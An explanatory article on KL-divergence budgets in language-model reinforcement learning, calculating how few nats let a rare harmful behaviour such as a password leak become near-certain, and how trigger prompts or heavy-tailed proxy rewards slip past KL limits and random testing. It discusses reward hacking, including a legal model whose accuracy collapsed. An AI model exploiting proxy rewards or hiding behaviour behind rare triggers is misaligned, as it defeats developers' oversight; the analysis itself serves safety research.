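# How many nats of KL divergence make a rare behaviour near-certain, and what ratio caps change

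## What does a KL budget limit?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers train a language model to score highly while limiting or penalising its KL divergence from an earlier version, hoping to preserve that version's good behaviour. A KL budget is a hard upper limit on this divergence. It applies to an average over all the new model's outputs, and the average can stay small even if one rare output becomes far more likely, which matters most when that output is dangerous.

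### Policies, proxy rewards and the reference policy

A policy assigns a probability to each possible output or action. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and software samples a reply from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples outputs from the policy, scores each one with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

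The reward is seldom exactly what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger flow of human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and they might reasonably score the cars on average vehicle speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. Average speed is then a proxy reward, a measured score that stands in for the real aim. Once training optimizes the proxy strongly, the correlation breaks down, and the trained policy produces longer commutes than the policy it started from. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as this outcome.

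Language models fail in the same way. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy counted case citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because replies stopped including an answer. They grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching the final answer line, and the share with a properly formatted yes or no dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%.

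The usual countermeasure is to keep the trained policy close to a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, gives the standard reason: the reference policy already encodes fluency, the ability to follow instructions, and information about which responses are reasonable. The traffic example suggests another reason. Designers choose a proxy with familiar behaviour in mind, so the proxy is most trustworthy on outputs the reference policy commonly produces.

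According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of RLHF, which takes its reward from a model of human preferences, still use a KL term against a reference as of 2026. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs with rule-based rewards that succeeded without one. It also calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can move without correcting the flaws in the proxy reward.

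Safety questions usually concern a kind of output more than any single string of words. An event is any set of outputs, such as all replies that reveal a password. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the event that an agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House, which includes every history that fits this description, whatever the email says. An event's reference probability, p, is the total probability that the reference policy gives to its outputs, and its new probability, s, is the total under the trained policy. Because an event can contain very many outputs, p can be far larger than the probability of any one of them.

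### An average of log ratios

To compute the KL divergence, take each output, divide its new probability by its reference probability, and take the logarithm of the result. Then average these log ratios, weighting each output by its probability under the new policy:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) × ln[ new(y) / reference(y) ], summed over all outputs y.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the log ratio is negative for an output that has become rarer, but the full average is never negative. It is zero only when the two policies are identical.

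To see how the average behaves, suppose a customer-service model has only three possible replies to a prompt: a short answer, a long answer, and a reply that leaks a customer's password. The reference policy leaks the password once in a million replies. Two trained policies differ from the reference in that one gives the long answer more often and the other leaks the password more often.

| | Reference | Wordier policy | Leakier policy |
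|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Long answer | 0.299999 | 0.499999 | 0.299 |
| Password leak | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.087 | 0.0059 |
| Largest ratio of new to reference probability | 1 | 1.67 | 1,000 |

For the wordier policy, the short answer has a probability ratio of 0.5/0.7, whose logarithm is −0.336. Weighted by the answer's new probability of 0.5, this contributes −0.168 to the KL divergence. The long answer has a ratio of about 1.67, a logarithm of 0.511 and a contribution of 0.255. The leak's probability has not changed, so its log ratio is zero and it contributes nothing. The KL divergence is the sum of these contributions, 0.087 nats.

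For the leakier policy, the short answer contributes nothing. The long answer is slightly rarer and contributes about −0.0010. The leak is now a thousand times as likely, which gives a log ratio of 6.9. But the new policy leaks only once in a thousand replies, so the leak contributes 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.0069. The sum is 0.0059.

By KL divergence, the wordier policy has moved about fifteen times as far as the leakier one. That ranking is sensible for judging style but bad for judging the risk of leaked passwords, because KL divergence weights the log of the thousandfold ratio by only one in a thousand.

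The divergence here runs from the new policy to the reference, so each output is weighted by its probability under the new policy. Lambert calls this direction the reverse KL and notes that it penalises a model heavily for putting substantial probability where the reference put little. The leakier policy's probability of leaking, a tenth of a per cent, is not yet substantial. The opposite direction would weight each output by its reference probability. In this example, the leak would then have a weight of one in a million, and the leakier policy's divergence would fall to about 0.001.

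The table uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. A log ratio of one nat means that an output has become 2.72 times as likely, 6.9 nats means a thousand times, and 20.7 nats a billion times. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the new policy's outputs. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the evidence that an observer who sees those outputs can expect to gain that they came from the new policy and not the reference. With the leakier policy, 999 replies in a thousand give almost no evidence, and the remaining one, the leak, multiplies the odds that the replies came from the new policy by a thousand.

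### Per token, per reply, and on which prompts

Interpreting a KL figure requires knowing whether it covers one token or a whole reply. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Their log ratios therefore add, so the divergence over a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

In a run by Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), described in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the average KL in the training log stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Replies ran to roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the logged figure would allow up to about 1.5 nats per reply. However, the log does not give an unbiased estimate of the divergence, because the training program sampled replies with altered settings but computed the log ratios from the unaltered model.

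A divergence measured on one set of prompts constrains the policy only on those prompts. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety instruction in front of every request but tested the model without it, because users of an open model may leave it out. They state that the small values in the log do not bound how much the model's rate of unsafe replies could change in plain chat. Even for the measured prompts, developers usually report an average, so a large change on one unusual prompt can go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones, much as the leak did among ordinary replies.

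### Budgets and penalties

A KL budget of K nats restricts training to policies whose divergence from the reference is at most K. A KL penalty instead subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence. It sets no hard limit, so a policy can diverge by any amount if the extra reward offsets the penalty.

Penalising KL divergence with a coefficient β is the Lagrangian form of limiting it, so the best policy under a given β is also the best policy under a budget equal to the divergence it reaches. But a developer who sets β does not know this budget in advance, because it depends on how much reward the policy can gain by moving away from the reference policy.

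Sahoo and Shenk's legal model was trained with a KL penalty throughout, with β set at 0.02. At that rate, one extra point of reward offsets fifty nats of divergence. This conversion is rough because their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), rescales rewards within each group of sampled replies, so the amount of divergence that a point offsets changes during training. The penalty did not prevent the collapse. A KL budget sets the total divergence allowed in advance, which makes it easier to work out what a given amount of divergence can do.

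### Impossible outputs and merely rare ones

An event that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under any policy within a finite KL budget. If the new policy gives any probability to an output whose reference probability is exactly zero, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and so is the average, however small the output's weight. The definitions in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) ensure this by treating a positive number divided by zero as infinity.

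This rarely helps with language models, because they rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash*, the last step of the network, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities and gives every token a positive one unless the software masks that token out. Every finite reply that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability, however small. Training a model to refuse a request makes compliance rarer but not impossible.

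Testing also can't easily distinguish a rare behaviour from an impossible one. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Wu and colleagues drew as many as 16,384 samples per question in their largest comparisons, far more than an ordinary safety test would use. A reply with a probability of one in a million would appear in a sample of that size about 1.6% of the time. So when a developer reports that the reference model never showed some behaviour, we can conclude that p is small, but we usually don't know how small.

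### The average and the maximum

A small KL divergence may not keep a model's behaviour almost unchanged, though people naturally assume it does because two policies with zero divergence are identical. Cohen and colleagues write that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference policy, "this method ensures they remain very unlikely", but they go on to question this. They worry about a reference policy that has learned to imitate trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator cannot rule out acts that those people would never commit, so it gives these acts some probability, which reinforcement learning can amplify.

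The ordinary reading has good support for common behaviours. Latif and colleagues cite Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that a divergence of κ nats can change any behaviour's frequency on the same prompts by at most the square root of κ/2. For the leakier policy above, that is about 5.4 percentage points. This is a meaningful limit for a behaviour that appears in 30% of replies, but for one that appears once in a million replies, it allows an increase of more than fifty thousand times the original frequency.

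Someone worried about the password leak would rather limit the largest ratio of new to reference probability that any output reaches. The logarithm of that ratio is the max-divergence between the two policies. Van Erven and Harremoës treat KL divergence and max-divergence as Rényi divergences of order one and infinity, and show that Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. Max-divergence is therefore never smaller than KL.

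*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the infinite-order divergence, or max-divergence, as the worst-case counterpart of KL. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records in a dataset, limits this divergence between an algorithm's output distributions on any two datasets that differ in one record.

In the password example, the wordier policy has the higher KL divergence, but its max-divergence is 0.51 nats, compared with 6.9 for the leakier policy. A KL budget limits the average log-ratio but not the maximum, which a ratio cap limits directly. We still need to work out what a limit on the average guarantees about an event that the reference policy almost never produces, given that about 20.7 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-billion event nearly certain.

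## How many nats make a rare behaviour near-certain?

The smallest KL divergence that makes an event certain is ln(1/p) nats, where p is the event's probability under the reference policy. For a one-in-a-billion event, this is 20.7 nats. The proof derives a lower bound on the divergence needed to give the event a chosen probability, then constructs a policy that meets the bound exactly.

### The minimum divergence

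Suppose an observer learns only whether the event happened. In the password example, this observer can tell a leak from a harmless reply but can't tell a short answer from a long one. Each policy then has just two outcomes. The event has probability p under the reference policy and s under the new one, and its absence has probability 1 − p under the reference and 1 − s under the new policy. The KL divergence between these two-outcome distributions is

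s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

It can never exceed the divergence between the full policies. To see why, take any output in the event. A policy's probability of producing that output is the probability of the event multiplied by the probability of the output given the event. The ratio of new to reference probability is therefore s/p multiplied by a ratio of conditional probabilities. The same holds for an output outside the event, with (1 − s)/(1 − p) in place of s/p. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, and averaging over the new policy's outputs gives the chain rule:

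KL(new ‖ reference) = two-outcome KL + s × (KL inside the event) + (1 − s) × (KL outside the event).

The KL inside the event compares how the two policies divide their probability among the event's outputs, given that the event occurs. The KL outside the event makes the same comparison for all other outputs. Neither can be negative, so removing them can only lower the total. A policy within a budget of K nats can therefore give the event probability s only if

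K ≥ s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing samples from two distributions in the same way can't make the distributions easier to tell apart. Someone told only whether a password leaked can't expect more evidence about which policy is running than someone who reads the whole reply.

The two trained policies from the password example show how much divergence the merging can discard. The wordier policy leaks as often as the reference, so its two-outcome divergence is zero, and all of its 0.087 nats come from the changed balance between short and long answers. The leakier policy's 0.0059 nats come almost entirely from the leak. Its divergence is about a millionth of a nat above the minimum because the extra leak probability came only from the long answer, rather than from both harmless answers in proportion.

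The chain rule is central to the mathematics of KL divergence, and *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026) includes versions of it among its axioms. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) applies the rule to a language model that chooses an agent's next step, such as which safety test to run. Many different replies can select the same test, so the paper uses a parser to sort each reply by the choice it expresses. The divergence between the old and new distributions of choices is never larger than the divergence between the old and new distributions of replies.

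### A policy that reaches the minimum

Multiplying the reference probability of every output in the event by s/p, and that of every other output by (1 − s)/(1 − p), gives a distribution that reaches the bound. The new probabilities still sum to one. Outputs keep their relative frequencies within the event and outside it, so the KL divergence within each group is zero and only the two-outcome divergence remains.

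*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same formula for training with a pass-or-fail reward. The event is an output passing an automatic check, and the formula gives the lowest divergence at which a policy can pass with a chosen frequency.

Setting s to 1 makes the event certain. The rescaling then removes every output outside the event and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by 1/p, which conditions the reference policy on the event. Every remaining output has the same log ratio, ln(1/p), so their average, the KL divergence, is also ln(1/p). Dymetman shows that any other policy that always produces the event has a larger KL divergence from the reference, and that the difference equals its KL divergence from the conditioned reference.

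Rejection sampling is one way to run this conditioned policy, as *RL's Razor* (2025) points out. It draws outputs from the reference policy and discards them until one falls in the event. For a one-in-a-billion event, that takes a billion draws on average for each output kept. The computation needed grows in proportion to 1/p, while the KL divergence grows only as log(1/p), so a small divergence doesn't mean the new policy was easy to find.

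The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. The conditioned policy gives zero probability to outputs that the reference policy commonly produces, so the divergence from the reference policy to the conditioned policy is infinite.

Because of the softmax, a language model can usually only approach certainty, which takes slightly less than ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence. If a one-in-a-billion event is raised to 99% probability, the event contributes 0.99 × ln(0.99/10⁻⁹) = 20.51 nats and its absence contributes 0.01 × ln(0.01) = −0.05, for a total of 20.46 nats.

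| Reference probability | Nats for certainty, ln(1/p) | Same cost in bits | Nats for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 6.78 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 19.9 | 13.62 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 29.9 | 20.46 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 39.9 | 27.30 |

A budget of 20 nats therefore rules out a 99% chance of a one-in-a-billion event, and a budget of 21 nats permits certainty. (Budgets well short of the full price still allow large increases, up to probabilities below 99%.)

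The lower bound also applies to events in the world that the outputs only influence, such as a customer losing money after a conversation. A given output affects the world in the same way whichever policy produced it, so the data-processing inequality still holds, with p as the event's probability under the reference policy. But a policy controls only its own outputs, so it may be unable to reach the bound for such an event. For example, a customer-service model can't make a fair coin more likely to land heads thirty times in a row, no matter how far it diverges from the reference policy.

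### Why the cost grows so slowly

Coin flips help to explain the logarithm. Suppose the reference policy writes down thirty fair coin flips, and the new policy must always write thirty heads. Each flip has a reference probability of one half, so fixing it as heads adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence. Because the flips are independent, their probabilities multiply and their KL divergences add. Thirty heads have a reference probability of about one in 1.07 billion, and always writing them requires 20.8 nats.

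Each extra nat makes it possible to guarantee an event 2.72 times as rare. A one-in-a-trillion event is a thousand times rarer than a one-in-a-billion event, but guaranteeing it takes only 6.9 more nats. Doubling the KL divergence from 20.7 to 41.4 nats is enough to guarantee an event with a probability of one in a billion billion.

Developers rarely know p precisely, but the required KL divergence grows slowly as p shrinks. An estimate of p that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the requirement by only 2.3 nats.

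Information theorists call ln(1/p) the surprisal of an event. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) calculates that English words have an average surprisal of 7.31 nats, based on frequency alone. That is about the surprisal of a particular sequence of ten or eleven coin flips. Three such words, chosen independently, have a combined surprisal of 21.9 nats, slightly more than that of a one-in-a-billion event.

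Language models use context to predict words, so they give real text a higher probability. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates an average of 2.56 nats per token. At that rate, eight tokens of ordinary English, or perhaps five or six words at three or four characters per token, come to 20.5 nats. A budget of 21 nats is therefore roughly enough to dictate one short phrase word for word. An ordinary twenty-token sentence would come to about 51 nats, so the probability of that exact sentence is far below one in a billion.

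The earlier essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring steering by the logarithm of a target's rarity. The method is to rank all possible outcomes by preference and find what share of them are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion target about 40. These figures match the table if the reference policy picks outcomes uniformly and the event is "an outcome at least this good".

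A nat is sometimes described as multiplying an event's odds by e, and this is roughly right over the whole range from very rare to near-certain. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to 99% multiplies its odds by about 99 billion, which has a natural logarithm of 25.3. This takes 20.46 nats, so each nat multiplies the odds by about 3.4 on average. The factor per nat isn't constant, though, since going from 99% to certainty makes the odds infinite and takes only another 0.26 nats. Dymetman therefore uses separate formulas for the change in log-odds and the KL divergence.

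### The probability of a behaviour, not of its wording

Making a behaviour certain takes fewer nats than making any single wording of it certain, because p is the total probability of all outputs that show the behaviour. Suppose a model could reveal a password in a million wordings, each with a reference probability of one in 10¹⁵. Together they have a probability of one in a billion. Making the model always reveal the password takes 20.7 nats, as long as it keeps using all million wordings in their original proportions. Making it always use one particular wording takes 34.5 nats. The difference, 13.8 nats, is the natural logarithm of a million.

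A developer learns little about a harmful behaviour by calculating the probability of one harmful sentence, even if making that sentence near-certain would far exceed the KL budget. Paraphrases, other languages and different formats all add to the behaviour's total probability p, which reduces the KL divergence needed to make it near-certain. Most feared behaviours are broad in this way.

Repeated opportunities also reduce the KL divergence needed. Suppose an agent takes a thousand actions in a run, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deleting a database. The chance of at least one deletion is about one in a million. Guaranteeing a deletion somewhere in the run therefore takes only 13.8 nats over the whole run, compared with 20.7 to guarantee one at a chosen step.

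Longer replies don't increase the divergence required either. Suppose the event is that a reply opens by revealing the password. After that opening, the conditioned policy chooses every token with the same probabilities as the reference policy, so the rest of the reply adds nothing to the divergence. A total of 20.7 nats averages 0.021 per token over a reply of 1,000 tokens, and 0.002 over 10,000. The divergence per token can therefore be tiny even when the opening of every reply has changed completely. Cohen and colleagues, who trained agents under total KL budgets of 10 and 20, advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

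Averaging the divergence over prompts shrinks it in the same way. If a policy always reveals the password on one prompt in a thousand, with a divergence of 20.7 nats on that prompt, and matches the reference on all the others, its average divergence is only 0.021 nats.

### What a budget permits and what training produces

The minimum KL divergence needed for a behaviour determines whether a policy with that behaviour can exist within the KL budget. For training to produce such a policy, the reward must also favour the behaviour, training must find it, and the network must be able to represent the policy.

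*RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect trained policies to come fairly close to the minimum KL divergence. It proves that, for a pass-or-fail reward, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that always pass. The proof assumes that the set of policies the network can represent has a convenient mathematical form. The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption and may miss the minimum.

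Dymetman built a small example in which training ends far from the reference policy conditioned on passing. The reference policy writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. About 35% of the reference policy's sequences pass, so always passing needs at least 1.05 nats. But the trained policy's last symbol could depend only on the middle one, so it could not reproduce the conditioned reference. With a very weak KL penalty, the trained policy passed almost every time by writing three zeros in 99.6% of cases.

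That policy diverges further from the reference than the conditioned policy would, because it gives almost no probability to eight of the nine passing sequences. Similarly, if a language model produced a rare behaviour in only one wording, its divergence would depend on how rare that wording was, and would be 34.5 nats in the password example. So 20.7 nats is a minimum for making a one-in-a-billion behaviour near-certain, and a real network may need more.

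Training may also never sample the behaviour. A run that samples ten million replies from a policy close to the reference has about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion reply, and a reward can't directly reinforce a reply that never appears. Training could still reach it by first reinforcing more common replies that make the rare one more likely.

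## What does a budget too small for certainty still buy?

A KL budget far below ln(1/p) can't make a rare event of probability p certain, but it can make the event millions of times as likely, because KL divergence weights each log ratio by the new probability.

### Partial amplification

Suppose a policy raises a one-in-a-billion event to 1%. The event is now ten million times as likely, a log ratio of 16.1, so it contributes 0.01 × 16.1 = 0.161 nats. All other outputs become slightly rarer and contribute −0.010. The two-outcome formula therefore gives 0.151 nats, less than a hundredth of the 20.7 nats needed for certainty.

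| New probability | Times as likely as before | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,000 | 0.0000059 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.013 |
| 1% | 10 million | 0.15 |
| 10% | 100 million | 1.75 |
| 50% | 500 million | 9.67 |
| 100% | 1 billion | 20.72 |

The first thousandfold increase in the behaviour's probability takes about six millionths of a nat. The final doubling, from 50% to certainty, takes 11 nats, which is most of the total divergence.

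Many feared behaviours can do harm without happening reliably. If a service sends a million replies a day and the reference policy leaks in one reply per billion, a leak happens about once in a thousand days. A policy that has moved by 0.013 nats can leak about a thousand times a day. If the behaviour is an irreversible action by an agent, one occurrence may be enough to do the harm.

### A ceiling on the new probability

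A developer usually starts from the budget and wants to know how likely the event could become. Solving the two-outcome formula numerically for a one-in-a-billion event shows that 1 nat allows a probability of about 5.9%, and 10 nats about 52%. There is also a simple ceiling that needs no numerical solution:

s ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

To prove it, split the logarithms in the two-outcome formula:

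K ≥ s ln(1/p) + (1 − s) ln(1/(1 − p)) − H(s), where H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

The second term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. H(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s, and it is at most ln 2, the value for a fair coin. Replacing H(s) with ln 2 gives K ≥ s ln(1/p) − ln 2, and rearranging gives the ceiling. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use this argument to derive a form of Fano's inequality, a standard tool for showing that any test among many hypotheses must often be wrong.

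| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability | Simple ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.68% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The ceiling is almost exact near 10 nats, where the event is about as likely as not. It is loose for small budgets because it never falls below ln 2/ln(1/p), which is 3.3% here. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a sharper version of Pinsker's inequality, which becomes s ≤ p + √(K/ln(1/p)) for a rare event. At 0.01 nats, this bound is 2.2% and the ordinary version's is 7.1%, but the true maximum is only 0.08%. For budgets this small, solving K = s(ln(s/p) − 1) for s is better, since the equation is nearly exact when s is small.

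Greater rarity gives little extra protection. With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-trillion event can reach a probability of 4.3%, compared with 5.9% for a one-in-a-billion event.

### Concentration on rare prompts

The same saving is possible across prompts if the budget limits KL divergence averaged over the prompt distribution, as it does in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). A policy can then use the whole budget on a few prompts. In the password example, certainty on one prompt in a thousand averaged 0.021 nats over all prompts. At that rate, an average budget of 1 nat would allow certainty on about 4.8% of prompts.

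Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the ceiling still holds when K, s and p are each averaged over many pairs of distributions, which here means over prompts. A policy therefore can't exceed the ceiling on its overall rate by concentrating the behaviour on a few prompts. Reaching a given rate that way takes more KL divergence than spreading the behaviour evenly. Producing a one-in-a-billion behaviour in 0.1% of replies takes 0.013 nats if the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt, and 0.021 nats if it is certain on one prompt in a thousand and almost absent elsewhere.

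But concentrating the behaviour on a few prompts can be more dangerous than spreading it out at the same overall rate. Anyone who knows a triggering prompt can produce the behaviour every time. Testing may also miss it. If one prompt in a thousand is a trigger, a random sample of a thousand prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. Making the behaviour certain also takes fewer nats on prompts where it was already less rare. If its reference probability on the triggering prompts were one in a thousand, the average over all prompts would be only 0.007 nats.

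A stricter constraint limits the divergence on every prompt separately, so a policy can't save divergence on ordinary prompts to use on unusual ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) state the KL budget in this per-prompt form in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Even then, a budget of 1 nat per prompt permits a 5.9% chance of the one-in-a-billion behaviour on each prompt.

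### Unlimited reward from rare outputs

The KL figures above don't depend on the reward, but the reward determines whether amplifying a rare event raises the average reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that, for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy stays within the budget and has an average reward above the target.

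The proof takes "reward above t" as the rare event and raises its probability from the reference value p(t) to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping the relative frequencies of outputs within the event and outside it. Every output in the event has a reward above t, so together they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, however large we choose c to be.

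A Pareto distribution makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose the reward is never below 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its average is 2, and the average among rewards above t is 2t. With c = 10, the construction gives these policies:

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability, 10/t | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 22 |
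| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 22 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.000017 | 22 |

All three policies have eleven times the reference policy's average reward, but the last needs almost 5,000 times less divergence than the first. Its high-reward outputs are much rarer and more extreme. If the new probability falls slightly more slowly than 1/t, the average reward grows as the divergence shrinks. Setting it to 1/t^0.8 with a threshold of ten billion gives an average reward of about 202 with a divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. Kwa and colleagues plot this version for a Student t-distribution, which is also heavy-tailed.

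The result can be extended to language models by rescaling the probability of each complete reply by a factor that depends only on its reward. Replies with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule, the divergence between the rescaled and original policies is no larger than the divergence between their reward distributions.

Tails much thinner than the Pareto's also meet the condition. Zhang and colleagues use Weibull distributions, for which the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t^θ) and the tail is heavy whenever θ is below 1. In their example, a policy chooses one of n independent random values. It picks the largest with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks at random. Always picking the largest would diverge from random choice by ln n nats, but the policy does this only c/ln n of the time, so the average divergence stays below c however large n becomes.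 The expected value of the choice still grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1).

With θ = 1/2 and c = 1, the deliberate picks contribute about 15 to the expected value when there are a million values to choose from, and about 29 when there are a trillion. The divergence is below 1 nat in both cases. The tail parameter determines how quickly the reward can grow at a fixed KL divergence. The original theorem does not specify this rate.

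### What happens to true utility

Kwa and colleagues divide the proxy reward into true utility, which is what the designers want, and an error. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed but utility is light-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with a vanishing KL divergence from the reference policy, while its average utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

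The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might find a different one. For a hard KL budget, Kwa and colleagues argue informally that training would tend towards them. They consider a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme each exploit is. Once extreme exploits supply most of the reward, a model that must give something up to stay within the budget loses much less reward by giving up some ordinary quality than by making exploits rarer. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that average utility would probably end up near its starting level.

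In this scenario the policy is no more useful than before, but it may still be unsafe. The theorem also holds with damage in place of reward. If the damage done by outputs is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any chosen amount of expected damage, some policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference causes that amount. Training would have to favour damaging outputs to produce such a policy, but the KL budget would not rule it out.

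### Light-tailed rewards

The proof also shows why thin tails change the result. Adding c to the average reward through outputs above a threshold t takes roughly c × ln(1/p(t))/t nats. For the Pareto reward, ln(1/p(t)) is 2 ln t, so the same gain takes fewer nats at higher thresholds. If the tail is exponential, with p(t) equal to e^(−t), the number of nats approaches c, and raising the threshold further makes little difference. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, ln(1/p(t)) is about t²/2, so the number of nats grows with the threshold and extreme outputs are an inefficient way to raise the average.

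Kwa and colleagues prove that, for a light-tailed quantity, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average, and that any gain disappears as the divergence approaches zero. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1, the gain is at most 0.41 for a budget of 0.082 nats, compared with 20 in the Pareto example, and at most 4.5 for ten nats. For tails between normal and exponential, the bound has an extra term proportional to K.

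*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact maximum gain for any reward and shows that a normally distributed reward reaches Mroueh's bound. The paper also estimates the maximum for two tasks, summarising posts and giving safe replies. Three common training methods, including GRPO, fell well short of it at every divergence tested, so developers may get considerably less reward at a given divergence than the theory permits.

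However, a limit on average reward does not limit the probability of a rare event. A budget of 1 nat still allows a one-in-a-billion event to reach a probability of 5.9%, whatever the reward's distribution. Light tails only reduce the reward gained by making such an event more likely.

Light tails also don't guarantee that more proxy reward means more utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise utility without limit if utility is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, but they say that real errors probably aren't independent. In one of their counterexamples, utility and error are both normally distributed with mean zero, but the error affects only outputs of middling utility. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards then brings average utility back to zero, because middling outputs with large errors outnumber good ones among the highest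 scores.

Current reward models show a similar pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), several of them score correct answers higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often vary more. Most of the very highest scores may therefore go to incorrect answers, so strong optimization could favour them even without a heavy tail.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

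Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They give more weight to the results on Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

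Sampling reveals little about very rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling scores unusually highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. With the same number of nats, a policy could always give replies that score as well as the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's replies.

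That calculation applies to only one exact string, and all the strings that score as highly could together be far more probable. The search also covered only a small part of the possible strings. The 16,000 sampled sequences are unlikely to include anything much rarer than one in 16,000, so they can't establish the shape of the tail at one in a billion. A policy could make a one-in-16,000 event certain with 9.7 nats.

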